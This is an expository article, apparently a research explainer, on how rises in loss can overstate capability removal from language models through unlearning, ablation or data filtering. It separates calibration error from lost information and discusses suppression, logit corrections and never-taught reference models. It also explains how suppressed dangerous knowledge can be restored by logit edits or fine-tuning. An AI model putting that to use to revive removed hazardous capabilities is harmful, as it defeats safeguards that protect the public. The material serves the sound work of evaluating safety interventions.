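# When a Rise in Loss Overstates the Removal of a Capability from a Language Model

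## Why a rise in loss is read as lost capability

Capability removal means trying to make a language model unable to do one kind of task while leaving its other abilities intact. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Developers worry most about dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons.

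A common way to check whether a removal worked is to measure the model's loss, a number for how badly the model predicts a piece of text. If the loss rises on virology papers and barely changes on everything else, researchers tend to conclude that the model has lost its knowledge of virology. This assumes that the rise comes from missing knowledge, but some of it can come from distorted output probabilities, suppressed words or unfamiliar formatting while the knowledge stays in the model.

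### From text to nats

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The GPT-2 tokenizer, common in small research models, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. At every position in a text the network computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

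Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same value to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) uses this fact to design an unlearning method. If all the logits are equal, every token is equally likely and, as *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 21* (2025) explains, the output gives no indication of what comes next.

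Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "Insulin lowers blood sugar" and only three tokens are possible: "sugar" with a logit of 3, "pressure" with 1 and "cells" with 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80, so "sugar" gets a probability of 20.09/23.80, or 0.844.

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative natural log of the probability a model gives to the actual next token, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, and one with probability 0.37 has a loss of about 1 nat. With "Insulin" as the starting context and invented probabilities for the other positions, the losses for the sentence are as follows.

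| Next token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| lowers | 0.200 | 1.61 |
| blood | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| sugar | 0.844 | 0.17 |
| . | 0.400 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.85 |

The four losses sum to 3.39, and $e^{-3.39}$ is 0.034, the probability that the model would produce exactly this continuation if it sampled its output. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, as *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* explains. Here the perplexity is 2.33, which means that on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.33 tokens.

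Loss does not reach zero on real text, because real text is partly unpredictable. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* splits cross-entropy loss into the entropy of the text and the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The entropy is the same for every model evaluated on the same texts, so if an altered model has a higher loss than the original on those texts, the whole increase is in the KL divergence.

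The loss on a single token has no upper limit, because minus the log of a probability grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so a token with a loss of 15 nats has a probability far below that of a blind guess. A few such tokens can raise the average substantially. If the loss rises by 20 nats on five tokens in every hundred and doesn't change on the rest, the average rises by a full nat. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that, when loss is used as a proxy for removal, the mean can be high while most of the text remains easy to predict.

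### Ablation, unlearning and data filtering

Every removal method starts by dividing text into a forget set, which covers the subject to be removed, and a retain set, which covers everything the model should still handle. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measure forgetting on PubMed articles and retention on biology preprints and on papers from physics, philosophy and other fields. Biology serves as an early warning because it is so close to medicine that a clumsy removal would damage it.

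Ablation deletes or overwrites part of a trained network, usually by setting weights or activations to zero. An ordinary model doesn't keep its knowledge of medicine in a separate part that can be removed cleanly, so recent methods prepare for the removal during training. Shilov and colleagues use selective gradient masking, which steers what the model learns from forget text into a small reserved set of weights. Roland and colleagues add a small module for each sensitive subject to the network's layers. Each module's output is multiplied by a switch of 0 or 1 before the layer adds the outputs together, so a developer can remove virology by setting its switch to 0. Neither method requires further training after ablation, which is convenient but leaves the output scores unadjusted. Shilov and colleagues warn that losses straight after ablation can be "superficially high".

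Unlearning is further training of a finished model to remove particular knowledge. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimising $-L_{\text{forget}}$, so each step pushes up the loss on forget text. Gradient difference minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, adding the loss on retain text to preserve the model's other abilities. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) tests both, along with negative preference optimization, which trains the model to avoid answers that reproduce the unwanted material. Other techniques work on the model's internal activations. Circuit breaking, a comparison method in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), trains small add-on weights to make the activations on forget text orthogonal to their original values while keeping the activations on retain text steady.

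With data filtering, the developer leaves the subject out of the training data, or out of the training loss, and trains a new model. O'Brien and colleagues filter whole documents in two stages. Documents with fewer than two terms from a keyword list pass without further checks, and a small classifier screens the rest. More than nine in ten documents passed at the first stage. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, since a harmless document can contain a few sensitive sentences. They use either loss masking or removal. Loss masking leaves the filtered tokens in the context but gives the model no training signal from predicting them. Removal also replaces each of these tokens with a placeholder, which makes the context less coherent but keeps the model from forming any representation of the hidden words.

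Researchers usually plot forget loss on the vertical axis against retain loss on the horizontal axis, so good methods lie towards the top left. Shilov and colleagues draw each training run as a line and each saved checkpoint as a point on it. They then compare methods at equal retain loss and treat the one with the higher forget loss as better at removal. Comparing at equal retain loss helps distinguish forgetting from general damage, which would raise loss on everything. It doesn't help distinguish forgetting from damage confined to how the model outputs the targeted subject, because both move a point straight up the plot.

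Vertical distances on the plot are also hard to interpret because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, lowering loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. Several teams therefore also report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training compute that the baseline model had used when its loss matched the altered model's.

### Why researchers use loss

Roland and colleagues define their goal as a model with low validation loss on the general text and the retained subjects, and high validation loss on the forgotten subjects. Using loss is practical because researchers only need to run the model on some held-out text, without having to write exam questions or grade answers.

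Loss is also smooth. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question from 0.05 to 0.20, but a wrong answer still has the highest probability. Accuracy is zero both times, but the loss on the right answer falls from 3.00 to 1.61 nats. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose switching from accuracy to perplexity for a similar reason, which is that perplexity separates better models from worse ones more reliably.

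The advantage matters most for small models. Removal researchers often have to train models from scratch, and many can afford only models that would fail hard tests even without a removal. Shilov and colleagues used models with 64 million and 254 million parameters, which were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons and other hazards. Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on medical exam questions and found even the unfiltered ones too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. If a model already scores at chance before a removal, the removal can't lower its score. Loss still varies among such models, and the variation is informative. According to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the losses of small models can track those of large ones even on tasks where the small models do no better than chance.

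*DataDecide* (2025) similarly finds that, at small scale, measures based on the likelihood of answers are at least as good as accuracy at predicting which training dataset will prove better. It also cautions that a measure counting the probability of all the answer options, including wrong ones, may partly reflect exposure to the subject. A model can assign high probability to medical language without being able to tell the right drug from the wrong one, and that probability can fall without the model losing the facts.

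Researchers also treat loss as a measure of capability in work unrelated to removal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for AI developers (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit on development (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

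Most of this support comes from ordinarily trained models, in which lower loss and greater ability tend to occur together. The two may not stay together in a network that has had a part removed or has been trained by gradient ascent on the forget text. Gradient ascent directly raises the loss, which is also the measure used to test for removal. Rathi and Radford make the same point about their own method, calling loss somewhat "privileged" by loss masking, and they also test their largest models with multiple-choice and free-response questions.

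### The inference in four premises

Written out in full, the argument from a higher loss to a lost capability has four premises:

1. The loss on forget text rose.
2. The rise reflects worse prediction of the subject's content.
3. Worse prediction means that the information is gone from the model.
4. Missing information means that users cannot get the capability.

Even the rise in loss can be a measurement error. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a bug in an earlier, unpublished version of its analysis. To batch prompts of different lengths, the software put filler tokens in front of the short ones, and the model then processed those prompts at the wrong positions. The loss on the correct answer to one prompt was 3.94 nats in the batch and 0.0012 nats when the same model processed the prompt alone. Comparisons across model families carry a related risk because different tokenizers give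 different scores, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

A real rise in loss may have little to do with the subject's content. Research papers have their own section headings, citation style and stock phrases. A model trained on no papers would predict these less well, so its loss on a virology paper would rise even at tokens that involve no virology. Roland and colleagues guard against this by keeping general scientific papers, processed in the same way, in every model's training data. Loss also rises when output probabilities are consistently too confident or not confident enough, so it helps to split the loss into calibration error and refinement loss.

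Even if the model does predict the content worse, the information may still be there. In the insulin sentence, if an intervention raises the logit of "pressure" from 1 to 5 while the logit of "sugar" stays at 3, the probability of "sugar" drops from 0.844 to 0.118. Its loss rises from 0.17 to 2.13 nats, and the average loss for the sentence rises from 0.85 to 1.34. Subtracting 4 from the logit of "pressure" restores the original prediction. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* describes unlearning methods that sometimes increase the loss this way, by amplifying tokens that already dominate instead of weakening the unwanted one.

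Finally, a user may get the capability from a model that lacks the information. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models, which had little internal knowledge of the removed biology, could still use such knowledge when it came in the prompt, for example from a search tool. In this case the rise in loss need not overstate the removal, but the model's lack of knowledge does not imply that the person using it lacks the capability.

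### What "gone" can mean

Researchers who write that a capability is gone may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the model does not show the capability by default. Under ordinary prompts, with its weights and output scores left as they are, it predicts text about the subject badly or answers questions about it wrongly. A raw forget loss, taken alone, is evidence only for this claim.

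A stronger claim is that a small correction, such as a fixed adjustment to the logits, a better prompt or a short round of fine-tuning, does not restore the capability. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each of their larger models on 512 sequences of forget text, about half a million tokens, and then measure its loss again to identify capabilities that are "truly removed rather than merely suppressed". They describe this amount of fine-tuning as a model of a limited adversary, and expect that much more data or compute would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. Such a claim therefore means little unless it states how much data and compute the correction could use.

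The strongest claim is that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, and only this is strictly removal. In suppression, the knowledge is still in the model but does not reach the output. Because nobody can tell which has happened by inspecting the weights directly, the practical standard is a never-taught reference, a model given the same training without the forget set. *Compared to What?* uses such a model alongside one that has the knowledge and others whose knowledge is deliberately suppressed, and finds that behaviour alone does not separate the suppressed models from the never-taught one. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, give a reason to expect suppression after fine-tuning, which typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath and can be revived with a little more training.

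A developer needs stronger evidence that a capability has been removed if it plans to release the model's weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers controls which corrections a user can try, and it can add classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them or edit the output scores, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Poor performance by default therefore gives very little protection for an open model, even if the forget loss is high.

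## Miscalibration and lost information

Part of the KL divergence in a model's loss is calibration error, which a remapping of the output probabilities could remove. The rest is information about the next token that is missing from the output probabilities. Only an increase in this second part could reflect lost knowledge, so interpreting a rise in loss requires knowing how much of it comes from each part.

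### The split of expected log loss

Let $X$ be a context, $Y$ the token that follows it, and $q$ the distribution that the model outputs for $X$. Contexts that receive the same $q$ form a group, and $c = P(Y \mid q)$ gives the true frequencies of the next token in that group. The model is calibrated if $c = q$ in every group. For example, if $q$ puts 70% on "sugar", then "sugar" must come next in 70% of the contexts in that group.

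Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the split for forecasts with any finite number of outcomes, with weather forecasting in mind. The proof takes three steps. Within a group $q$ is constant, so the average loss there is

$$E[-\log q(Y) \mid q] = -\sum_y c(y)\log q(y).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y c(y)\log c(y)$ turns this into

$$\sum_y c(y)\log\frac{c(y)}{q(y)} \;-\; \sum_y c(y)\log c(y) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, q) + H(c).$$

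Averaging over all groups then gives

$$E[-\log q(Y)] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(Y\mid q)\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[H(Y\mid q)\big]}_{\text{refinement loss}}.$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so a calibrated model has no calibration error and all of its loss is refinement loss.

Let $g$ be any function that maps $q$ to another distribution. Since $g(q)$ is also constant within a group, the same steps show that the remapped loss is $E[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,g(q))] + E[H(Y\mid q)]$. The refinement term doesn't depend on $g$, and the other term is zero when $g(q) = c$. Refinement loss is therefore the lowest loss that any remapping of the outputs can reach, and calibration error is the difference between the current loss and that minimum. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues,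 2025) proves this as a theorem. It also reports that an image classifier's calibration error and refinement loss reached their lowest points at different times during training.

Good calibration does not show that a predictor has knowledge. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of an event that has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time overall, but the forecast doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of case. Its refinement loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.325 nats for a forecaster who can tell them apart. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes the equivalent for text, which is a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each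 token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also split refinement loss further:

$$E[H(Y\mid q)] = I(Y;X\mid q) + H(Y\mid X).$$

The mutual information $I(Y;X\mid q)$ is the information the context contains about the next token beyond what $q$ already provides. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy of the text itself, which no removal method changes. Any rise in refinement loss after a removal therefore equals the amount of information the outputs have lost.

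### Biases and temperatures leave refinement unchanged

A fixed logit bias $b$ changes the model's output to $q'(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{b_y}$, and a temperature $T$ changes it to $q'(y) \propto q(y)^{1/T}$. Anyone who knows $b$ or $T$ can recover $q$ from $q'$ by subtracting the bias from the logits or multiplying them by $T$. Two contexts therefore have the same $q'$ only if they had the same $q$, so the groups stay the same, as do the true frequencies and entropies within them. The refinement loss is therefore unchanged, and any increase in loss is calibration error.

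Bröcker reaches the same conclusion through sufficiency. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone with only the first could produce a forecast that has the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the second. The first then carries at least as much information about the outcomes as the second. When a change is reversible, the old and new forecasts are each sufficient for the other, so they carry the same amount of information.

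The argument requires a positive, finite temperature, since an infinite one makes every output uniform. The biases must also be finite, because a bias of minus infinity gives a token zero probability in every context and erases the information its probability carried. Finally, the bias must be the same in every context. If it applies only in some contexts, the output may not show which ones, and then nobody could subtract it reliably. A bias that applies throughout the forget set but nowhere else still acts as a fixed bias when researchers measure loss only on forget text. Deleting part of a network need not meet any of these conditions, and it can raise both calibration error and refinement loss.

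Temperature scaling became a standard correction after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. The method divides every logit by a single positive temperature, fitted on held-out data. For a 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 classes, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy stayed the same because the division doesn't change which logit is highest. The paper also reports that late in one ordinary training run, the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

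### Tripling the logits

Suppose a model answers two-way questions with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is calibrated, and its loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or a gap of $\ln 9 = 2.20$ between the two logits. Now suppose some intervention triples every logit. The gap grows to 6.59 and the odds to $9^3 = 729$ to 1, so the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 729/730, or 99.86%. It prefers the same answers as before and is still right 90% of the time. When it is right, the loss is close to zero. When it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of only 1/730 and costs 6.59 nats:

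$$0.9\ln\tfrac{730}{729} + 0.1\ln 730 = 0.001 + 0.659 = 0.66 \text{ nats}.$$

Multiplying the logits by 3 leaves the model's answers exactly as accurate as before, and dividing them by 3 restores the loss to 0.325. But a researcher who treats the original loss as full knowledge and the loss from pure guessing, $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, as none would conclude that the model had lost 91% of its knowledge. Multiplying the original logits by 4 instead would raise the loss to 0.88, above the loss from guessing, with accuracy still at 90%.

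Berta and colleagues analyse a simple version of this in theory, using a linear classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. The length of its weight vector sets its confidence, and the direction sets how well it separates the clouds. Refinement loss depends only on the direction, and for any direction better than chance, some rescaling removes all the calibration error. Fitting can also find such a rescaling from data. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) doubled the logits of a small synthetic model. Fitting a bias and a temperature then removed over 90% of the added loss, and the fitted temperature was 1.987.

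### What a fitted correction can measure

With a real model nobody knows $c$, so researchers choose a family of corrections, fit the best member on some text and measure how far it lowers the loss on other text. The gain from a correction $g$ is

$$L(q) - L(g(q)) = E\big[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,q)\big] - E\big[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,g(q))\big] \;\le\; \text{calibration error},$$

where $L$ is the expected loss. The gain falls short of the calibration error by however much miscalibration the correction leaves behind. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, show that the gain on held-out data is therefore a lower bound in expectation, whichever family the researchers choose. A particular test sample can still give too high a figure by chance. The fitting and test data must be separate, because a correction fitted on the test tokens can exploit their accidents and show a gain where there is no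 calibration error.

A large held-out gain is good evidence that raw loss overstated the damage. A small gain is ambiguous, because the calibration error may be small or the family may lack the right correction. Berta, Braun and colleagues measured how much a simple family can miss, using classifiers with 3 to 26 classes. They fitted a separate model to the relation between the classifiers' predictions and the real labels, then drew new labels from that model so that the true calibration error was known. Fitted temperatures and matrix corrections recovered a median of 4% to 14% of the squared calibration error, while a more flexible method based on decision trees recovered 30%. These figures are for squared error rather than log loss, but the inequality has the same form for both.

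A more flexible family of corrections can come closer to the full calibration error, but it needs more data. Guo and colleagues tried multiplying the logits by a fitted matrix, whose number of parameters is about the square of the number of classes. On their 100-class network, this correction raised the confidence gap from 16.5 to 25.5 percentage points. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that one small neural network used as a correction increased held-out loss on four of seven language models.

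Estimating the full calibration error of a language model is infeasible. The estimate requires $c$, the frequency of each next token among contexts with the same $q$. But $q$ consists of some 50,000 continuous numbers, so two contexts in a test set almost never share it. Almost every group therefore contains a single observed token, which is far too little data to estimate a distribution over 50,000 tokens.

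The usual remedy is to put similar predictions into bins. Even if the bins record only whether each token's probability is above or below one in 100,000, the GPT-2 vocabulary gives about $2^{50{,}257}$ possible bins, a number with more than 15,000 digits. The difficulty goes beyond binning. Bairaktari (2025) notes in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* that, for one natural definition of distance from calibration, even testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan and Hu (2024) propose a weaker definition that avoids this exponential growth, but find that natural ways of strengthening it make it intractable again.

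### Usable information

Even with unlimited data, the full calibration error would be the wrong quantity for judging a removal. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard language models, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that shared a state. The theorem doesn't cover the output distribution, but the last layer typically expands a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of logits, so different states will normally produce different distributions too.

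If every context has its own $q$, every group contains one context, and $P(Y\mid q)$ is the same as $P(Y\mid X)$. The lost information $I(Y;X\mid q)$ is therefore zero, and all loss above the entropy of the text counts as calibration error. This would be true even of a network with random weights, since the theorem already holds before training. The ideal remapping would recover the prompt from the far decimal places of $q$ and give the right continuation, so all the knowledge of virology would come from the remapping.

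Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with this kind of problem by restricting who does the predicting. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's theory the messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader without that power learns nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define uncertainty relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, as the lowest expected loss that any member can reach:

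$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

Usable information is how much this falls when the predictor sees $X$ instead of nothing. Unlike Shannon information, it can increase through computation, since decrypting the messages makes them easier to use.

For a removal test, the input is the model's output $q$ and the family is a set $\mathcal{G}$ of permitted corrections, which gives a refinement loss relative to that set:

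$$R_{\mathcal{G}} = \inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}} E\big[-\log g(q)(Y)\big].$$

Enlarging the family of corrections $\mathcal{G}$ can lower $R_{\mathcal{G}}$ but never raise it. A correction that uses only temperatures and fixed biases cannot decode the prompt, so what it recovers comes from the model's own ranking of the tokens and a fixed table of adjustments. The restricted quantity can also be estimated, and Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size and is looser for more complex families. The measured split depends on the family, so a claim that a certain share of the loss is calibration error is incomplete unless the family is specified.

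The same definition applies inside the network if we replace $q$ with activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can contain a lot of information about an answer in a form too complex for a simple reader to use.

### Three hard cases

Three variations on the 90% model test whether the split gives sensible answers. The table shows the unrestricted split for each, treating each distinct output as one group. Losses are in nats and rounded.

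| Model | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Logits tripled | 90% | 0.661 | 0.335 | 0.325 |
| Answer never sampled | 0% | 14.141 | 13.816 | 0.325 |
| Answers reversed | 10% | 2.083 | 1.758 | 0.325 |
| Filtered and overconfident | 55% | 1.094 | 0.406 | 0.688 |
| Uniform guessing | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

In the first variation, the model can also reply "unsure", and it gives that reply all but a millionth of the probability. The remaining millionth is divided between the two real answers at 9 to 1, as before. It would take about a million samples to get a real answer, and the loss is very high. Lowering the logit of "unsure" by 20 brings the loss back to 0.327. The knowledge is suppressed, and splitting the loss into calibration error and lost information correctly attributes nearly all of it to calibration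 error.

A user who can edit the logits has the full capability, but sampled text alone gives almost none of it. If the model instead gave the same distribution for every question, no remapping could recover anything, and refinement loss would rise to 0.693. The split covers only what reaches the output, so the answers might still be present in the activations. Refinement loss can therefore rise when the capability has only been suppressed earlier in the model.

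The reversed model gives 90% to the wrong answer in nine cases out of ten. It scores far below chance, which is possible only if something in the network separates right answers from wrong ones. Swapping the two probabilities restores the original model, so refinement loss has not changed. Temperature scaling cannot make this swap, because no positive temperature changes which answer ranks first. The best it can do is flatten the output to 50–50, for a loss of 0.693. A fixed bias doesn't help either when both answers are correct equally often. If these were the only corrections tried, the knowledge would appear entirely lost. Multiplying the logits by −1 would recover it here, but the correction has to apply to the answer options only, because over a whole vocabulary it would favour the least plausible tokens.

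The filtered model was trained without medical texts. It picks the right answer 55% of the time, perhaps from clues in the wording, but its confidence in its answers is 90%. Its loss is 0.769 nats higher than the original's. Dividing its logits by about 11 removes 0.406 nats of that increase, more than half, and the corrected loss of 0.688 is nearly the same as guessing. A large reduction from rescaling therefore shows that the raw loss exaggerated the gap, but it isn't evidence that the model still has the knowledge. The increase that remains after correction shows how big the gap is.

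On ordinary text, a model whose training data was filtered to exclude virology will underestimate how often a word like "capsid" occurs. A fixed bias can correct this, so the mistake counts as calibration error, even though knowing which words a field uses is a small part of knowing the field.

### The never-taught reference

A loss of 0.688 looks like ignorance because uniform guessing gives a loss of 0.693. For free text, uniform guessing is a poor standard. It gives 10.8 nats per token, and no competent language model has a loss near that on virology papers, even if it has never read one, because most of the tokens are ordinary English and the model can predict many of them from grammar and the surrounding sentence. Measured against uniform guessing, a model that lacked the subject would appear to have kept most of it. The tripled and filtered models show that the guessing loss isn't a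 maximum either, since overconfidence can push a model's loss close to it or past it whether or not the model has the knowledge.

Weather forecasters use a better baseline called climatology, which always forecasts the long-run frequency of each outcome. Bröcker builds it into his version of the split. The equivalent for text assigns each token a probability equal to its frequency in the forget set. This baseline still doesn't separate what a removal should change from what it should leave alone. It includes the vocabulary of virology, which a model never taught virology would lack, but ignores context, which that model would use well.

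The never-taught reference has the combination that the test needs. Since its training leaves out only the forget set, its loss on forget text reflects everything a model can do from general language and neighbouring subjects. With corrected losses for the original model, the altered model and the reference, the share of the knowledge that has disappeared from the outputs is

$$\frac{R_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{original}}}{R_{\text{never-taught}} - R_{\text{original}}}.$$

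Taking the filtered model as the reference, the tripled model scores 0%, whereas raw loss against uniform guessing gave 91%.

The reference model also needs correcting, using the same family of corrections fitted on the same text. Suppose an altered model is calibrated and has a loss of 0.688, so that its answers are no better than the reference's. Compared with the reference's raw loss of 1.094, it would appear to have lost only 47% of the knowledge, because overconfidence inflates the reference's raw loss. On free text, a bias fitted on virology papers also teaches any model some of the field's vocabulary, and fitting the same kind of correction to all three models gives each of them that help.

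A never-taught model is expensive because it requires a second training run, and its reliability as a reference depends on how well the developer found the forget text. If virology passages remain in its training data, its loss will be too low and the removal will look more complete than it was. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found measurable disagreement between models that differed only in their random seed, so a small difference between an altered model and a single reference may be due to chance.

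## Suppressed vocabulary and the trained logit bias

A language model can have a high loss on virology text because words like "capsid" have very low logits in every context. It may still rank "capsid" above "capsule" wherever a virologist would write "capsid". If each word's logit is too low by a fixed amount, the extra loss is calibration error, and a logit bias can remove it. Shilov and colleagues train such a bias before reporting most of their losses, because ablation can leave the relevant tokens with extremely low probabilities.

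### How a subject's words get low logits

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, derive how training moves the bias $b_k$ that an image classifier adds to the logit of class $k$. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Training moves each bias against its gradient. The correct class's bias therefore rises, while every other class's bias falls in proportion to the probability the model gives it. A class with no training images is never correct, so its bias only ever falls. The same formula applies to the tokens of a language model.

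Data filtering puts a subject's words in this position, since a token that occurs only in the removed text is never a training target. The downward push on the token's logit weakens as its probability falls. Under plain gradient descent on the bias alone, each tenfold drop in probability takes about ten times as much training as the one before. But a language model can also lower the logits of many such tokens together. It computes each logit from its internal state and a vector of weights for that token, the output embedding. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models have barely trained on, explains that the output embeddings of these tokens come to share a direction. A constant vector in the internal state can then give all of them highly negative logits in every context.

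Unlearning pushes the words down directly. Write $h$ for the model's final internal state and $w_y$ for the output embedding of the correct token, so that the token's logit is $w_y \cdot h$. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w_y$ by $-\eta(1-p_y)h$. In a different context with state $h'$, the same token's logit then changes by

$$-\eta\,(1-p_y)\,h\cdot h'.$$

The internal states of different contexts usually share a component, which tends to make $h\cdot h'$ positive. The word therefore becomes less likely even in text unrelated to the forget set. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) finds that one common direction of the output embeddings tracks the log of a token's output probability, so a single internal change along that direction could shift the probabilities of many tokens in all contexts.

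Unlike filtering, gradient ascent also keeps pushing at full strength as $p_y$ approaches zero, because the factor $1-p_y$ approaches 1. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) switches the push off once the correct token's margin is low enough. Until then, it lowers the correct token's logit and raises those of its strongest competitors, with the largest increases for the most likely ones. The competitors vary with context, so a fixed bias can undo only part of the change.

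Ablation can suppress a vocabulary even if the network was never trained to avoid it. This happens if the deleted part raised the logits of virology terms when they were needed, while the rest of the network kept those logits low. After the deletion, the logits stay low all the time. Training with selective gradient masking makes this likely.

A suppressed word and a word the model never learned can have equally low logits, but only the suppressed word is sure to have had a useful ranking before it was suppressed. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examines 99 tokens that the developers of Google's Gemma 3 models deliberately left unused. Their embeddings are more alike than those of ordinary tokens, so the model has little basis for ranking one above another. A one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on logic problems with these tokens as symbols took about 5,000 steps to reach roughly 90%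 accuracy, compared with fewer than 500 when the symbols were adjectives or letters. Few technical words are this isolated, because tokenizers split most of them into pieces that also occur elsewhere.

### One suppressed word in ten

Suppose the correct next token has a loss of $\ell$ nats, and some intervention lowers its logit by $a$. Other tokens in the same context may drop by the same amount. If $s$ is the total probability that all the affected tokens had beforehand, including the correct one, the new loss is

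$$\ell' = \ell + a + \ln\!\big(1 - s + s\,e^{-a}\big).$$

Suppose a token has a loss of 2.0 nats, or a probability of 0.135, and its logit is lowered by 10. If it is the only suppressed candidate in its context, $s$ is also 0.135, and the new loss is $2 + 10 + \ln 0.865 = 11.85$ nats. Uniform guessing over the 50,257 GPT-2 tokens has a lower loss, 10.82 nats. A user who previously got the token about once in seven samples would now get it about once in 140,000.

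If this happens to one token in ten on the forget text, the mean loss rises by 0.985 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7. (The true rise is slightly smaller, because the other nine tokens become a little more probable when a suppressed alternative loses its probability.) But the differences among the suppressed logits are unchanged, so adding 10 to each of them restores every loss to its original value.

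The rise in loss from suppressing a token also depends on how much of the original probability the other suppressed words hold. The table shows the same token's new loss as that share increases.

| Probability of all suppressed candidates | Loss after a drop of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.135 | 11.85 |
| 0.50 | 11.31 |
| 0.90 | 9.70 |
| 0.99 | 7.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 |

If the logits of all plausible words drop by the same amount, their probabilities stay the same and the loss doesn't change. Technical terms scattered through ordinary English are near the top of the table, while text in another language is nearer the bottom because most candidates at each position belong to that language. But text in another language has many more affected positions. If suppressed candidates held 99% of the probability at every position, the loss on each token in this example would rise by 5.4 nats, and so would the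 average loss.

### Selective gradient masking

To prepare a network for ablation, Shilov and colleagues divide its weights before training. In each layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. They also reserve 64 hidden units in the layer's feed-forward part, which has 2,048 units in the smaller of their two main models and 4,096 in the larger. The weights leading into and out of these reserved heads and units are the forget weights, and the rest are retain weights. Three training rules determine which weights learn from which text.

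| Training text | Forget weights during prediction | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | In use | Forget only |
| Labelled as retain | Zero | Retain only |
| Unlabelled | In use | Both |

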